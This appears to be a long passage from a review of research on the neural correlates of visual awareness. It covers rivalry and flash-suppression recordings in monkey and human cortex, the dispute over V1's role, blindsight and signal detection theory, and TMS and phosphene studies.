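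These shares are lower than the 90 per cent reported in 1997. The difference may come from the choice of recording sites, the pictures, the analysis or mistakes in inferring the percept from gaze. But the main result holds even when the monkeys don't report what they see with a lever, and the share rises from ML to AM, so the gradient continues within IT. A monkey might still notice to itself that it is seeing a face, which the philosopher Ned Block called the problem of the bored monkey. Hesse and Tsao reply that the monkey has less opportunity to do so while following a jumping spot, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

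More surprisingly, the neurons also seemed to respond to the hidden picture. With up to 128 recording sites on a single probe, Hesse and Tsao could look at many neurons on one trial instead of averaging one neuron over many trials. When the monkey viewed a single picture, the activity of the group fell into two clusters, one for the face and one for the object. During rivalry, it mostly fell in between. In ordinary viewing, an eye movement across the object reduced the activity of the face neurons, but in rivalry, an eye movement made while the monkey saw the object set off a burst of activity, as if the neurons were also responding to the invisible face.

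Hesse and Tsao calculated that seeing mixtures could explain the pattern only if the monkey saw an even blend of the two pictures on 50 to 70 per cent of trials. Their human viewers reported no mixture on most trials. Yilmaz and colleagues found that mixtures make up a substantial part of rivalry, but Hesse and Tsao had designed their pictures to keep mixtures rare, and a typical period of seeing one picture lasted about seven seconds.

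In a further experiment, Hesse and Tsao tested whether the neurons carried information about the hidden picture. They used three images, A, B and C. In some blocks A competed with B, and in others A competed with C. They took only the trials on which the monkey's gaze showed that it saw A, then trained a decoder to tell from the neurons' activity whether the hidden picture was B or C. The decoder was right on 74 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When B or C was the visible picture, decoding from the same neurons was right on 88 per cent of trials.

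Errors in reading the monkey's gaze can't account for the 74 per cent. The error rate in the human test was 7 per cent. If the monkey really saw B or C on that share of trials, a decoder that scored 88 per cent on those trials and guessed on the others would be right only about 53 per cent of the time. However, the data came from only one recording session in ML, with 66 selective neurons. Among these, neurons that distinguished strongly between B and C when they were visible tended to do so when they were hidden too, so there was no sign of a separate set of cells reserved for the conscious image.

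The same population of IT neurons represents both pictures, but represents the visible one better. Hesse and Tsao suggest two ways this could work. Each neuron's firing rate could be a weighted mixture of its responses to the two pictures, or some impulses could represent the visible picture and others the hidden one, distinguished by their timing. Their data fit both accounts, but a 2026 finding of rapid alternation between seen and unseen images is relevant to deciding between them.

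### Neurons in the human temporal lobe

Kreiman, Fried and Koch (2002), in *Single-neuron correlates of subjective vision in the human medial temporal lobe*, recorded from 14 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe. This region, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, includes the hippocampus and amygdala. It receives signals from late visual cortex but is not usually counted as visual cortex.

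The experiment used flash suppression, and the patients nearly always saw only the newly flashed picture. One neuron in the amygdala responded to photographs of Bill Clinton and no other pictures in the set. It fired 2.8 impulses a second at rest, 15.1 when Clinton appeared alone and 9.2 when Clinton was the new picture. When Clinton was the old picture, still in front of one eye but no longer visible, the neuron did not fire reliably above its resting rate.

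Of 428 neurons, 51 were selective and had enough trials to analyse. Thirty-five of them (69 per cent) followed the percept. The other 16 did not respond while both pictures were present, even when the patient saw the neuron's preferred picture. None of the 51 responded to a suppressed picture. The suppressed picture seems to have less effect here than in IT, where it clearly affects firing, but a small sample with few repetitions can miss weak responses. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, later found that such neurons do fire for their preferred picture when the person fails to see it, though the responses were weaker, later and more spread out in time than when the person saw it.

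Even so, these neurons follow the percept about as well as any in the brain, and there is good reason to think seeing doesn't depend on them. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* cites extensive evidence that the medial temporal lobe serves memory for facts and events, not visual perception. On this view, the neurons register what a person has recognised so that it can be remembered later, and their activity would be a consequence of awareness. A close match with the percept is therefore poor evidence by itself that a region produces the experience.

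### Neurons in human visual cortex

Recordings from single neurons on the outer surface of the human visual cortex are very rare, because hospitals usually attach the wires that can detect single neurons to electrodes meant for deep structures. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) report such recordings from four people awaiting or undergoing assessment for epilepsy surgery. They implanted five small 96-channel arrays in the lateral occipital complex, an area at the back and side of the brain that responds to the shapes of objects. They separated the image from the percept in three ways.

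In backward masking, a picture appeared for 16 milliseconds and a patterned mask followed after a variable delay. The patients then named what they had seen. In the two arrays with the clearest results, neurons selective for a category responded roughly 40 to 60 per cent more strongly to pictures the patients identified than to those they missed. Longer delays make a picture easier to see but also give the neurons more time to respond before the mask arrives, so Vanhoyland and colleagues compared trials with similar delays. In one array, seen pictures could be decoded more accurately than missed ones in every group of delays, but in the other this was true only at intermediate delays.

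In three patients, flash suppression with a face and a place gave results much like those from monkeys. Of 36 selective neurons, 23 (64 per cent) followed the percept. But the response was graded, as in macaque IT, and 35 of the 36 changed their firing less than when the researchers replaced the picture in both eyes. The patients did not report anything during these trials, but they had confirmed beforehand that the suppressed picture vanished completely. Because the experiment used only one pair of pictures, it could not test whether the neurons carried information about the identity of the hidden one.

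Vanhoyland and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate, from moment to moment during binocular rivalry, whether the activity looked more like a response to the face or to the place. In three arrays, the estimate began to favour the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed the button to report it. A fourth array did not show this early signal. The fifth was in a patient who could not tell the two pictures apart during rivalry, so there was no clear percept to compare with its activity.

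Part of the 1.5-second lead is the time it takes to respond. Leopold and Logothetis's monkeys took a median of 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to press a lever even when the stripes physically changed. People in rivalry may also wait to respond until one picture has taken over completely, and a typical transition lasted 1.4 seconds in the study by Yilmaz and colleagues. The decoder may therefore have detected a face that was already partly visible, rather than one the person had yet to see.

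The comparison with other regions doesn't establish where a switch begins either. Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues found in *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* (2018) that medial temporal neurons signalled the new percept about one second before the report. Medial frontal activity changed about two seconds before the report, but did not indicate which picture was coming. Vanhoyland and colleagues warn that differences between patients or instructions could produce a gap of half a second, and they don't treat the earlier signal they recorded as proof that the occipital cortex starts the switch.

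### What follows from the gradient

In both monkey and human recordings, neurons in late visual cortex match the percept more closely than most neurons in V1 do. But some early neurons also follow the percept, and the unseen picture has a measurable effect even in IT, so the recordings don't show a division between unconscious early areas and conscious late ones.

This gradient could arise no matter where in the cortex the experience takes place. If each visual area slightly favoured the winning image and passed that bias on, the bias would grow from one stage to the next, and the last stage would follow the percept best simply because it comes last. Signals also travel back from later areas to earlier ones, and Logothetis considered it possible that neurons in early areas follow the percept only because later areas have already selected an image. In either case, the gradient would indicate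 how far the competition had gone at each stage without identifying which stage a person needs in order to see.

So the recordings do not show that late visual cortex is sufficient for awareness. When a face neuron in IT followed the percept, V1, the other visual areas and the rest of the brain were working too. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex also follow the percept. Because IT represents both the seen and the unseen picture, Hesse and Tsao leave open where and how the brain finally separates them. Vanhoyland and colleagues state that their results do not establish causality or show that the lateral occipital complex is necessary.

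The recordings also don't show that early areas are dispensable. Neurons in the retina keep responding to both images during rivalry, yet ordinary sight depends on the retina. V1 might likewise be necessary as a source of input, and it might contribute more than that. A person who sees a face sees the exact position and tilt of its edges, and an experiment that tests only whether a neuron responds more to the face than to the sunburst can't show which area supplies that detail. The minority of early neurons that do follow the percept could also matter more than their number suggests, depending on where they send their signals. Leopold and Logothetis mention preliminary signs that many of these neurons in MT lie in the deep layers of the cortex, but they had no such information for V1.

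## Does activity in primary visual cortex follow what is seen?

Few of the V1 neurons that Leopold and Logothetis recorded changed their firing with the percept. A year before those results appeared, Crick and Koch (1995) argued in *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?* that people are not directly aware of activity in V1, though they may be aware of activity in other visual areas. Their main evidence was the anatomy of the macaque brain.

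### An argument from anatomy

*How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block, 1996) sets out the reasoning behind this hypothesis. Visual consciousness makes visual information available for the direct control of reasoning and decisions, which the frontal cortex carries out. Anatomists know of no direct connection from V1 to the frontal cortex in macaques. If the human brain has the same layout, V1 activity is not part of the neural correlate of consciousness. The hypothesis is compatible with people normally needing V1 to see, just as they need the retina.

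Daniel Pollen objected that he saw no reason why the neurons underlying perception must communicate directly with those involved in decisions. Block traces the problem to two meanings of "conscious". In one sense, information is conscious if it is ready for direct use in reasoning, speech and action, and the conclusion then follows almost by definition. But "conscious" can also refer to subjective experience, which might well depend on activity that influences decisions only indirectly. Crick and Koch had suggested that visual consciousness consists of activity reverberating between the thalamus and the lower layers of visual cortex, but they did not explain why this couldn't happen in V1.

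Block accepted their conclusion anyway, for a reason he found elsewhere in the same paper. A white page looks white both in daylight and under a yellowish lamp, although it reflects different light in each. V1 neurons were thought to respond to the reflected light rather than to the constant colour people see. They also seemed to respond to stripes too fine for anyone to make out. So unless people are badly wrong about their own experience, they do not experience most of what V1 represents. This argument excludes only the V1 neurons that fail to match experience, and others may match it quite well.

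### Adapting to stripes too fine to see

He and MacLeod (2001), in *Orientation-selective adaptation and tilt after-effect from invisible patterns*, showed observers stripes too fine to distinguish from a uniform field. Afterwards, the observers needed more contrast to detect test stripes with the same orientation than test stripes at right angles to it. The unseen stripes also changed the apparent tilt of the test stripes, as visible stripes do. Orientation-selective neurons in visual cortex must therefore have responded to stripes that the observers could not see. These effects do not show which area adapted, but V1 is the most likely, because it is the first cortical stage and its neurons respond to the finest detail.

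He, Cavanagh and Intriligator (1996), in *Attentional resolution and the locus of visual awareness*, had found a similar result with crowding, in which a striped patch seen out of the corner of the eye becomes hard to make out when similar patches surround it. People could not tell which way the crowded stripes tilted, yet they adapted to them about as strongly as to stripes shown alone. Together with the normal after-effects that earlier researchers had found during rivalry, this suggested that V1 keeps responding normally when an image disappears from awareness.

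Blake, Tadin and colleagues (2006), in *Strength of early visual adaptation depends on visual awareness*, suspected that the earlier experiments had used patterns with too much contrast. An after-effect grows with the contrast of the pattern that causes it, then levels off. A simple version of the curve is

R = c² / (c² + s²)

where R is the strength of the after-effect as a share of its maximum, c is the contrast and s is the contrast that produces half the maximum. Suppose that s is 10 per cent and that suppression has the same effect as halving the contrast. For a pattern at 80 per cent contrast, R falls only from 0.98 to 0.94, which an experiment could easily miss. For a pattern at 10 per cent, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

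When Blake and colleagues lowered the patterns' contrast, both rivalry and crowding did weaken the after-effects. In one rivalry experiment, the longer a moving pattern stayed out of sight, the weaker its after-effect was. Cutting the pattern's contrast to about half had a similar effect to suppression, while removing the pattern for the same periods weakened the after-effects much more. So after-effects build up normally during suppression only if the hidden pattern is high in contrast. Evidence from rivalry and crowding therefore no longer supports the idea that V1 is unaffected by a loss of awareness. He and MacLeod's result still stands, because it requires only that people adapt to an invisible pattern to some extent.

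### Why scanners and electrodes disagree

Functional MRI suggests that V1 follows the percept much more closely than single-neuron recordings indicate. In 2000, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere scanned three people during rivalry between two sets of stripes, one with about four times the contrast of the other. The BOLD signal in V1 increases with contrast, and it rose when people began to see the high-contrast stripes and fell when they began to see the low-contrast ones. On average, these changes were 56 per cent as large as when the stripes physically alternated, and the percentages in the next few visual areas were no higher.

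In 2001, Tong and Engel set up rivalry at the blind spot, which has no light receptors because the optic nerve leaves the eye there. The patch of V1 that represents this part of the visual field receives signals only from the other eye. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2022) write in *Neural representations of competing stimuli along the dorsal and ventral visual pathways* that activity in this patch closely followed what participants perceived. This points to competition between the eyes before their signals have combined.

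The monkey recordings and the human BOLD results disagree partly because Leopold and Logothetis reported how many neurons reliably changed their firing, whereas BOLD depends on the total activity of all the neurons. The Stanford group therefore used Leopold's recordings to calculate the average change in firing. Compared with the change when the stripes physically alternated, the change during rivalry was 33 per cent as large in V1, 23 per cent in V2 and 27 per cent in V4. On this measure the rise from V1 to V4 disappears, partly because V4 neurons that fire more for a hidden image offset those that follow the percept. The BOLD changes in people were still nearly twice as large as these averages.

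BOLD and neuronal firing in V1 can diverge within the same monkeys, which a difference between monkeys and people can't explain. Alexander Maier and colleagues measured both BOLD and electrical activity in a study published in 2008. When they took an image away, both signals fell. When the image stayed on the screen but a form of flash suppression hid it from the monkey, BOLD fell while the neurons kept firing much as before.

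Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), from Maier's laboratory, have since reviewed the possible explanations in *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?* They note that electrodes also pick up slower voltage changes, called the local field potential, which mostly reflect the input that neurons receive. In V1 this signal followed the percept, as BOLD did. Later visual areas may therefore send V1 feedback that changes with the percept and affects blood flow, but is too weak to change V1's firing much. If so, V1 sends on much the same signals whichever picture the person sees. Alternatively, electrodes may tend to miss the kinds of neuron that influence blood flow most. Carlson and colleagues consider the matter unresolved.

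BOLD and neuronal firing in V1 probably differ only in how much they change with perception. Average firing did change in the V1 neurons that Leopold recorded, and in those that Bahmani and colleagues recorded under flash suppression. Even so, a large change in BOLD is poor evidence that the output of V1 follows what a person sees.

Results conflict in a similar way one step earlier, in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1. Neurons there did not follow an alternating percept in Lehky and Maunsell's monkeys, but two studies in 2005 found that the BOLD signal did in people. Both studies used coloured images and always showed the same colour to the same eye, so neurons sensitive to colour could have affected the result. Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, instead showed three people black-and-white stripes that rotated in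 opposite directions in the two eyes. The signal from the suppressed eye was almost as low as when the researchers removed its image, although the time course was clear in only three of the six hemispheres.

The thalamic relay receives feedback from V1, which may explain why the relay's BOLD signal changes. Few researchers would conclude that the experience of the stripes takes place in the relay. The same caution applies to V1 when the only evidence is that its BOLD signal follows the percept.

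### Attention or visibility?

People usually pay attention to the picture they can see, so a signal that appears to follow what is seen may instead follow attention. The Stanford group thought attention was unlikely to explain their result, partly because their viewers found the two sets of stripes equally engaging, but the group did not control attention.

In 2011, Watanabe and colleagues varied visibility and attention separately, in an experiment Koch describes in Scientific American's *Consciousness Does Not Reside Here*. They showed seven people faint drifting stripes in one eye and a flickering ring around them in either the same eye or the other. People could see the stripes when the ring was in the same eye, but not when it was in the other. On half the trials, participants had to look for a particular letter among those appearing on the ring, which drew their attention away from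 the stripes. On the rest, they ignored the letters.

Attention to the stripes raised the BOLD signal in V1 whether people saw them or not. Visibility had no detectable effect on the signal, and a decoder could not predict from it whether a person had seen the stripes. Koch welcomed this as support for the 1995 hypothesis.

The evidence that visibility has no effect is weak, however, because a small effect can go undetected. In 2013 Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger used a similar design and found that V1 responded less when the stripes were invisible. They attributed the different outcome mainly to the number of trials, about 250 per condition in their study compared with about 90, according to Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*. All else being equal, the additional trials make the random error in an average about 40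 per cent smaller. The two results are compatible if visibility affects BOLD in V1, but less than attention does.

Even the 2013 result does not link V1 to awareness itself. Moving the flickering pattern from one eye to the other changes whether people see the stripes, but it also changes which V1 neurons the pattern excites and inhibits, and that alone could reduce V1's response.

### Thousands of V1 neurons under continuous flash suppression

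Chen and colleagues recorded 3,004 orientation-selective neurons in V1 of two macaques, compared with only a few dozen in Leopold and Logothetis's work. They gave the neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and watched the surface layers of the cortex through a microscope. They showed one eye drifting stripes for a second. On some trials they showed the other eye nothing, and on others they showed it a CFS pattern of random black and white squares that changed ten times a second.

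Chen and colleagues measured how much more strongly neurons responded to stripes at the neurons' preferred tilt than to stripes at other tilts. The flashing pattern reduced this difference by 84 per cent in monkey A and 61 per cent in monkey B. The reduction depended on which eye a neuron preferred.

| Neurons' preferred eye | Loss in monkey A | Loss in monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| The eye that saw the flashing pattern | Complete | Complete |
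| Neither (responded about equally to both eyes) | 86% | 68% |
| The eye that saw the stripes | 78% | 42% |

Most of the neurons responded about equally to both eyes, so the flashing pattern greatly weakened the signal that V1 as a whole could send on. In monkey A, Chen and colleagues also recorded from V2 and found a loss of 80 per cent.

Yet the weakened activity still carried information about the stripes. A decoder chose among twelve tilts, so guessing would have been right about 8 per cent of the time. With the flashing pattern present, the decoder was right on 82 per cent of trials in monkey A and 90 per cent in monkey B, compared with 90 and 92 per cent without the pattern. Chen and colleagues then trained a neural network to reconstruct the image of the stripes from the neurons' activity. The flashing pattern made the reconstructions much worse in monkey A but made little difference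 in monkey B. The researchers suggest that enough information survives for the brain to judge tilt roughly, but probably not enough for it to recognise objects unconsciously.

That suggestion goes beyond what they measured. They decided when to stop training the network based on its progress on activity recorded without the flashing pattern. The poor reconstructions in monkey A therefore show that the network needed longer to learn from the weakened activity, not that the detail had gone. They also did not test whether later areas could recognise anything.

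The large losses do not contradict the earlier finding that few V1 neurons follow the percept. Chen and colleagues compared stripes shown alone with stripes shown alongside a flashing pattern, whereas rivalry keeps the images constant. Their figures therefore include all of the flashing pattern's effects on V1, even any unrelated to awareness. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still and never reported what they saw, so the stripes may sometimes have been visible, especially to monkey B.

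Experiments under anaesthesia suggest that much of this suppression does not depend on awareness. Bassler, Emming and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*, showed mice similar conflicting images and recorded 1,004 neurons in V1 and the neighbouring area. The flashing pattern weakened the responses of 30 per cent of them, strengthened those of 13 per cent and had no reliable effect on the rest. Overall, responses fell even more in anaesthetised mice. But when the flashing pattern disappeared and the stripes remained, responses returned to their earlier level only in awake mice. Nobody knows whether mice experience anything like rivalry, and the effect in mice depended strongly on which eye a neuron preferred. However, the results of Bahmani and colleagues in anaesthetised macaques also suggest that much of the suppression does not depend on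 awareness.

### Choosing the picture and seeing it

Even if V1's activity is not part of the experience, it could help determine which picture a person sees. According to one proposal, conflicting images make V1 respond weakly, which makes its activity unstable enough for rivalry to begin. Carlson and colleagues tested this idea in two macaques. When conflicting stripes appeared in the two eyes at once, V1 neurons fired less than they did for one eye's stripes alone. The drop came 150 to 250 milliseconds after the stripes appeared, roughly when people start to experience rivalry.

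In flash suppression, where one eye's stripes appeared 800 milliseconds before the other's, the drop did not occur at that time. Carlson and colleagues compared these trials with ones in which the second eye received the same stripes as the first. V1 neurons at first fired more when the stripes conflicted than when they matched, probably because the new stripes excited neurons that had not yet adapted. An image can therefore disappear without a general drop in V1 activity. Carlson and colleagues suggest that adaptation to the first image may make it disappear by weakening the responses of only some neurons.

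Stronger evidence for a role of V1 comes from the way a new percept spreads. When the rival patterns are ring-shaped, the one coming into view often starts at one point and sweeps round the ring like a wave. An experimenter can start a wave by briefly raising the contrast of a small part of the hidden pattern. *On Randolph Blake*, an account of Blake's career, describes how Hugh Wilson, Blake and Sang-Hun Lee found a way to confine and measure these waves in 2001. Lee, Blake and David Heeger later used functional MRI to follow the waves across the surface of V1.

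Carlson and colleagues describe how these waves still crossed V1 when the viewers were busy with a task at the centre of the screen, but no longer appeared in later visual areas. V1 can apparently switch without the rest of the visual system switching too. If the viewers did not see the change, a switch in V1 is not enough for awareness of it. But people concentrating on something else can't say what the ring looked like, so they may have seen it change without noticing.

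Mo and colleagues measured how strongly V1 and later areas represent the seen and unseen images. They scanned ten people during rivalry between stripes of different tilts and ten during rivalry between dots moving in opposite directions; one person did both. They estimated the strength of each image from the pattern of BOLD activity, then compared the seen image's advantage during rivalry with its advantage in a replay, when only one image was present. A score of 1 meant that the two advantages were equal, so the measured activity showed no trace of the unseen image. For the stripes, the score in V1 was between about 0.3 and 0.6, so V1 represented both images but favoured the seen one. In V4 the score was indistinguishable from 1. However, the unseen motion was still detectable in MT, and Hesse and Tsao decoded unseen images from neurons in IT, well beyond V4. V4 may therefore have kept some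 information about the unseen stripes that the scanner could not detect.

These results fit the idea that V1 gives one image an advantage and that later areas increase it. They do not show whether V1 activity is also part of the experience. He and MacLeod's invisible stripes show that orientation-selective activity in the cortex, probably in V1, is not sufficient for seeing. But part of a neural correlate of consciousness need not be sufficient on its own. V1 could supply the fine detail of a visible face and still produce no experience when later areas fail to respond. To rule that out, researchers would need to find people who see such detail normally without any activity in V1.

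## What does damage to or stimulation of visual cortex do to seeing?

V1 in each half of the brain represents the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses V1 on the left can no longer see anything to the right of where they are looking with either eye. No known patient sees normally in such a blind field, but some respond to things there that they say they can't see. Researchers still dispute whether these people really see nothing. If they do see something, that would suggest some visual awareness is possible without V1.

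### Blindsight

Ernst Pöppel and colleagues published the first report in 1973. Silvanto (2015), in *Why is “blindsight” blind?*, describes how their patients moved their eyes towards lights in the blind field while reporting no visual experience of them.

A year later Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues published tests on a man known as DB, whose surgeons had removed V1 on the right side. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements matched the position of a flashed light only weakly, but he was much more accurate when reaching for it with a finger. He also did well above chance when guessing whether a figure was an X or an O, or whether a line was horizontal or vertical. Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight. However, Phillips (2021) notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded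 Conscious Vision* that DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. DB was therefore probably judging the tilt of lines without recognising shapes.

The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left V1 in a traffic accident when he was eight, though the part that serves the centre of gaze survived. In some conditions he can judge the direction of a moving stimulus in his blind field almost perfectly. In 2011 Persaud and colleagues gave him weaker stimuli in his normal field than in his blind field, so that he judged both equally well. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, report that he said he was aware of the stimulus on 43 per cent of trials in the normal field and 3 per cent in the blind field.

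Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) looked for the same thing in monkeys that had lost V1 on one side. When a light had appeared in the affected field, the monkeys nearly always touched the correct place. In a second task, the monkeys had learned to give a separate response on blank trials, which had no light. When a light appeared in the affected field, they usually gave the response for a blank. A person who had no experience of the light would do the same, but so might a person who had a faint, odd experience that resembled a blank more than an ordinary light.

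### The criterion problem

Human patients have the same difficulty when they have to answer yes or no. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why. Suppose each trial produces a signal in the brain that varies at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 without a light and 1.5 with one. The difference between the averages, written d′, measures how sensitive the person is to the light. To answer "Did you see a light?", the person has to adopt a criterion, a level that the signal must exceed before they say yes.

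In a forced-choice test, the light appears in one of two intervals and the person has to say which. They need no criterion, because they can choose the interval with the stronger signal. If they do, they will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d′ = 1.5 this is 86 per cent.

| | Neutral criterion (0.75) | Cautious criterion (2.75) |
|---|---|---|
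| Says "yes" when there is a light | 77% | 11% |
| Says "yes" when there is no light | 23% | 0.3% |
| Picks the right interval in forced choice | 86% | 86% |

The cautious person denies seeing about nine in ten lights but still picks the right interval 86 per cent of the time, which looks just like blindsight. A criterion of 2.75 is realistic for GY. In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey measured his criterion for yes-or-no answers at about 2 standard deviations above the neutral point, which is 0.75 in this example. He had almost no bias in forced choice.

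### Degraded sight or none?

Phillips argues that people with blindsight do see, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing. If so, they should report more experience when the question or the available answers make them less cautious.

In 2001, Stoerig and Barth asked GY to press a button when he saw something, and he almost never pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press it when he was aware of something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of that field. In another experiment, GY knew where black circles might appear. At two positions, he detected 98 and 97 per cent of them and reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent of trials.

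Another patient, SL, lost her left V1 in a stroke. Mazzi, Savazzi and Silvanto (2017), in *On the “blindness” of blindsight*, report that she judged tilt, colour and contrast above chance on trials where she denied seeing anything. When they let her use a four-step scale from no experience to a clear one, she was above chance only when she reported at least a faint experience. She was not just rating everything higher, since in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* she reported no experience on 70 to 99 per cent of trials without a stimulus, depending on the feature she was judging.

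Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast ones with high contrast. They base their case for unconscious vision on faint patterns that are still or slow. They also distinguish awareness that something is there from awareness of the feature a patient has to judge, since a vague sense of something happening can't explain how a person tells left from right. SL often reported awareness in tasks where her answers were no better than chance, and GY may have learned to notice cues such as his own eye movements.

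They also ask why GY would be so much more cautious about one side of his visual field than the other. In the 2011 experiment he bet money just as readily on his answers in the blind field as in the normal field, so he was not generally reluctant to commit himself there. But his bets in the blind field were a poorer guide to which of his answers were correct.

Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from its position that a traffic light is red, as reliably as someone who sees the colour. GY may likewise have used experiences in his blind field that he did not count as visual. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless someone can say what else such experiences do.

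Michel and Lau argue that the criterion may be partly perceptual. Sensory activity may have to exceed some level before it produces any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet nobody has a faint experience of an elephant each time. In the example above, a signal of 2 could produce an experience of a dim light that the person declines to report, or it could produce no experience, and the percentages in the table would be the same in either case.

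For stationary stimuli, Azzopardi and Cowey found in 1997 that GY's sensitivity (d′) was lower when he answered yes or no than in forced choice, even after they corrected for the difference between the tasks. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same in two macaques with V1 damage on one side. This finding seemed to rule out simple caution, because a fixed criterion, however cautious, does not change d′. But a criterion that moves from trial to trial adds noise, which lowers the measured d′. If the criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1.5 would appear as 1.06. Phillips adopts this explanation, which Azzopardi and Cowey had proposed. Michel and Lau reply that GY's criterion may have been unstable because he had no experience of the stimulus to guide it.

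Behaviour alone probably can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a response below the criterion means. If Phillips is right, people can have some visual experience after losing nearly all of V1 on one side. If Michel and Lau are right, some vision survives without awareness, but it doesn't follow that the missing awareness was located in V1. Silvanto suggests that losing V1 may leave later areas responding too weakly for awareness, since V1 is their main source of input.

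### Seeing movement without V1

The best candidates for conscious vision without V1 involve movement. In 1917 George Riddoch examined ten soldiers with wounds to the occipital lobe. Five could detect movement in their blind fields but not the other attributes of the moving object, according to *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* (Giaschi and Good, 2003). Riddoch had no scans, so some of V1 may have survived in these men. GY has described the movement in his blind field as like shadows, but he has also said in an interview that he doesn't see anything there. By then he had taken part in experiments for many years, which may have changed both his vision and how he talked about it.

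Dominic ffytche and Semir Zeki therefore tested three other patients in a 2011 study. All three reported visual experience of movement in their blind fields, and scans confirmed V1 damage in two of them. Mazzi and colleagues object that the experimenter checked for eye movements only by watching the patients' eyes. A small glance he missed could have brought the stimulus into the part of the visual field where the patient could see.

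*Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, 2023) describes a man, ST, who had a stroke in his early fifties. He could not detect stationary dots in his blind field but saw the same dots when they moved quickly. In the scanner, checkerboards drifted up or down in that field, and he reported the direction and how certain he was. He was right every time when the patterns were coarse, fast and high in contrast. He was at chance with fine patterns, but still very certain when they were fast and high in contrast.

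Beyh and colleagues compared the patterns of BOLD activity from trial to trial. In V5, which still had a direct connection from the thalamus, a consistent pattern appeared only in conditions where ST was certain. These included about half of the blank trials, on which he said with moderate or high certainty that something had moved. The screen was also empty on the other blank trials, so the stimulus can't explain the difference in V5 activity. But there were only 20 blank trials, and ST rated his certainty about the direction of movement, which need not match how vividly he saw it. His stroke also spared the part of V1 that serves central vision, so although the study is good evidence that V5 activity accompanies the experience of movement after severe V1 damage, it can't exclude a contribution from what was left of V1.

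### Interrupting V1 and MT

A TMS pulse can disrupt V1 in a healthy person before the brain has time to reorganise. Signals from the eyes reach V1 within about 40 milliseconds, but a pulse there suppresses awareness most when it arrives about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus. By then, later visual areas have had time to send signals back to V1. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, such feedback is essential for awareness.

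In *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area* (2001), Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested whether awareness of motion depends on feedback from MT to V1. A pulse over MT made people see a moving phosphene, although nothing had reached their eyes. They then gave a second pulse over V1 at various delays. When it came roughly 5 to 45 milliseconds after the first, people no longer saw the phosphene or saw it without motion. They concluded that early feedback from MT to V1 is critical for awareness of motion.

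The timing fits that conclusion, but other explanations remain. A pulse over V1 also affects V2 beside it, and V1 sends signals forward to MT, so the second pulse may have disturbed activity in MT. A sudden burst of abnormal firing in V1 may also do more harm than a lasting loss of V1, just as occasional silencing did more harm than lasting loss in Quintana and colleagues' mice.

MT, also called V5, can be disrupted more directly with TMS. *Cerebral visual motion blindness* (1992) describes how TMS over a patch of cortex about one centimetre across, where V5 should lie, made people completely but temporarily blind to motion. In *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2018), pulses over V5 interfered with judgements of fast motion when they came just 53 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, earlier than for slow motion. Fast motion may reach V5 by a direct route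 that bypasses V1. The paper concludes that this early processing, which contributes to judgements of motion, is separate from awareness of it.

### Phosphenes after V1 loss

People who are blind because of damage to their eyes can see phosphenes, or spots of light, when researchers stimulate their visual cortex. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years recognised some letters from the phosphenes produced by stimulating V1 through 96 implanted electrodes. Visual experience therefore doesn't require working eyes. Similarly, if stimulating later visual cortex produces phosphenes in someone without V1, then some visual experiences don't require V1.

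In 2000 Cowey and Walsh tried this with GY, who saw phosphenes when they stimulated his intact hemisphere but not when they stimulated the damaged one. *Awareness in primary visual cortex* treats V1 as indispensable partly because of this result. But GY later saw phosphenes in his blind field when researchers stimulated MT on both sides at once. According to Mazzi and colleagues, the strength of stimulation on the intact side affected whether he saw them, so the intact hemisphere, with its V1, may have produced the experience. It may also contribute to the after-images GY sees in his blind field, since they appear only if the original image extended into his normal field.

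The strongest evidence that seeing does not require V1 came in 2014, from two patients whose V1 had been completely destroyed on one side. When Mazzi and colleagues stimulated only the damaged hemisphere, over the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal cortex), both patients saw phosphenes in the blind field. Their reports depended on the strength of the pulse in the same way as those of healthy people. In scalp recordings from one of these patients and a further patient, brain activity first differed between trials with and without a phosphene 70 to 100 milliseconds after the pulse, near the stimulated site.

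Mazzi and colleagues take this to mean that V1 is not essential, though it usually matters. Activity could still have spread from the parietal cortex to V1 in the other hemisphere, and scalp recordings might miss a weak response there. Even so, these patients' results are hard to explain with a theory that requires V1 to receive feedback about that part of the visual field, since the V1 tissue that represented it was gone.

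### Imagery, dreams and hallucinations

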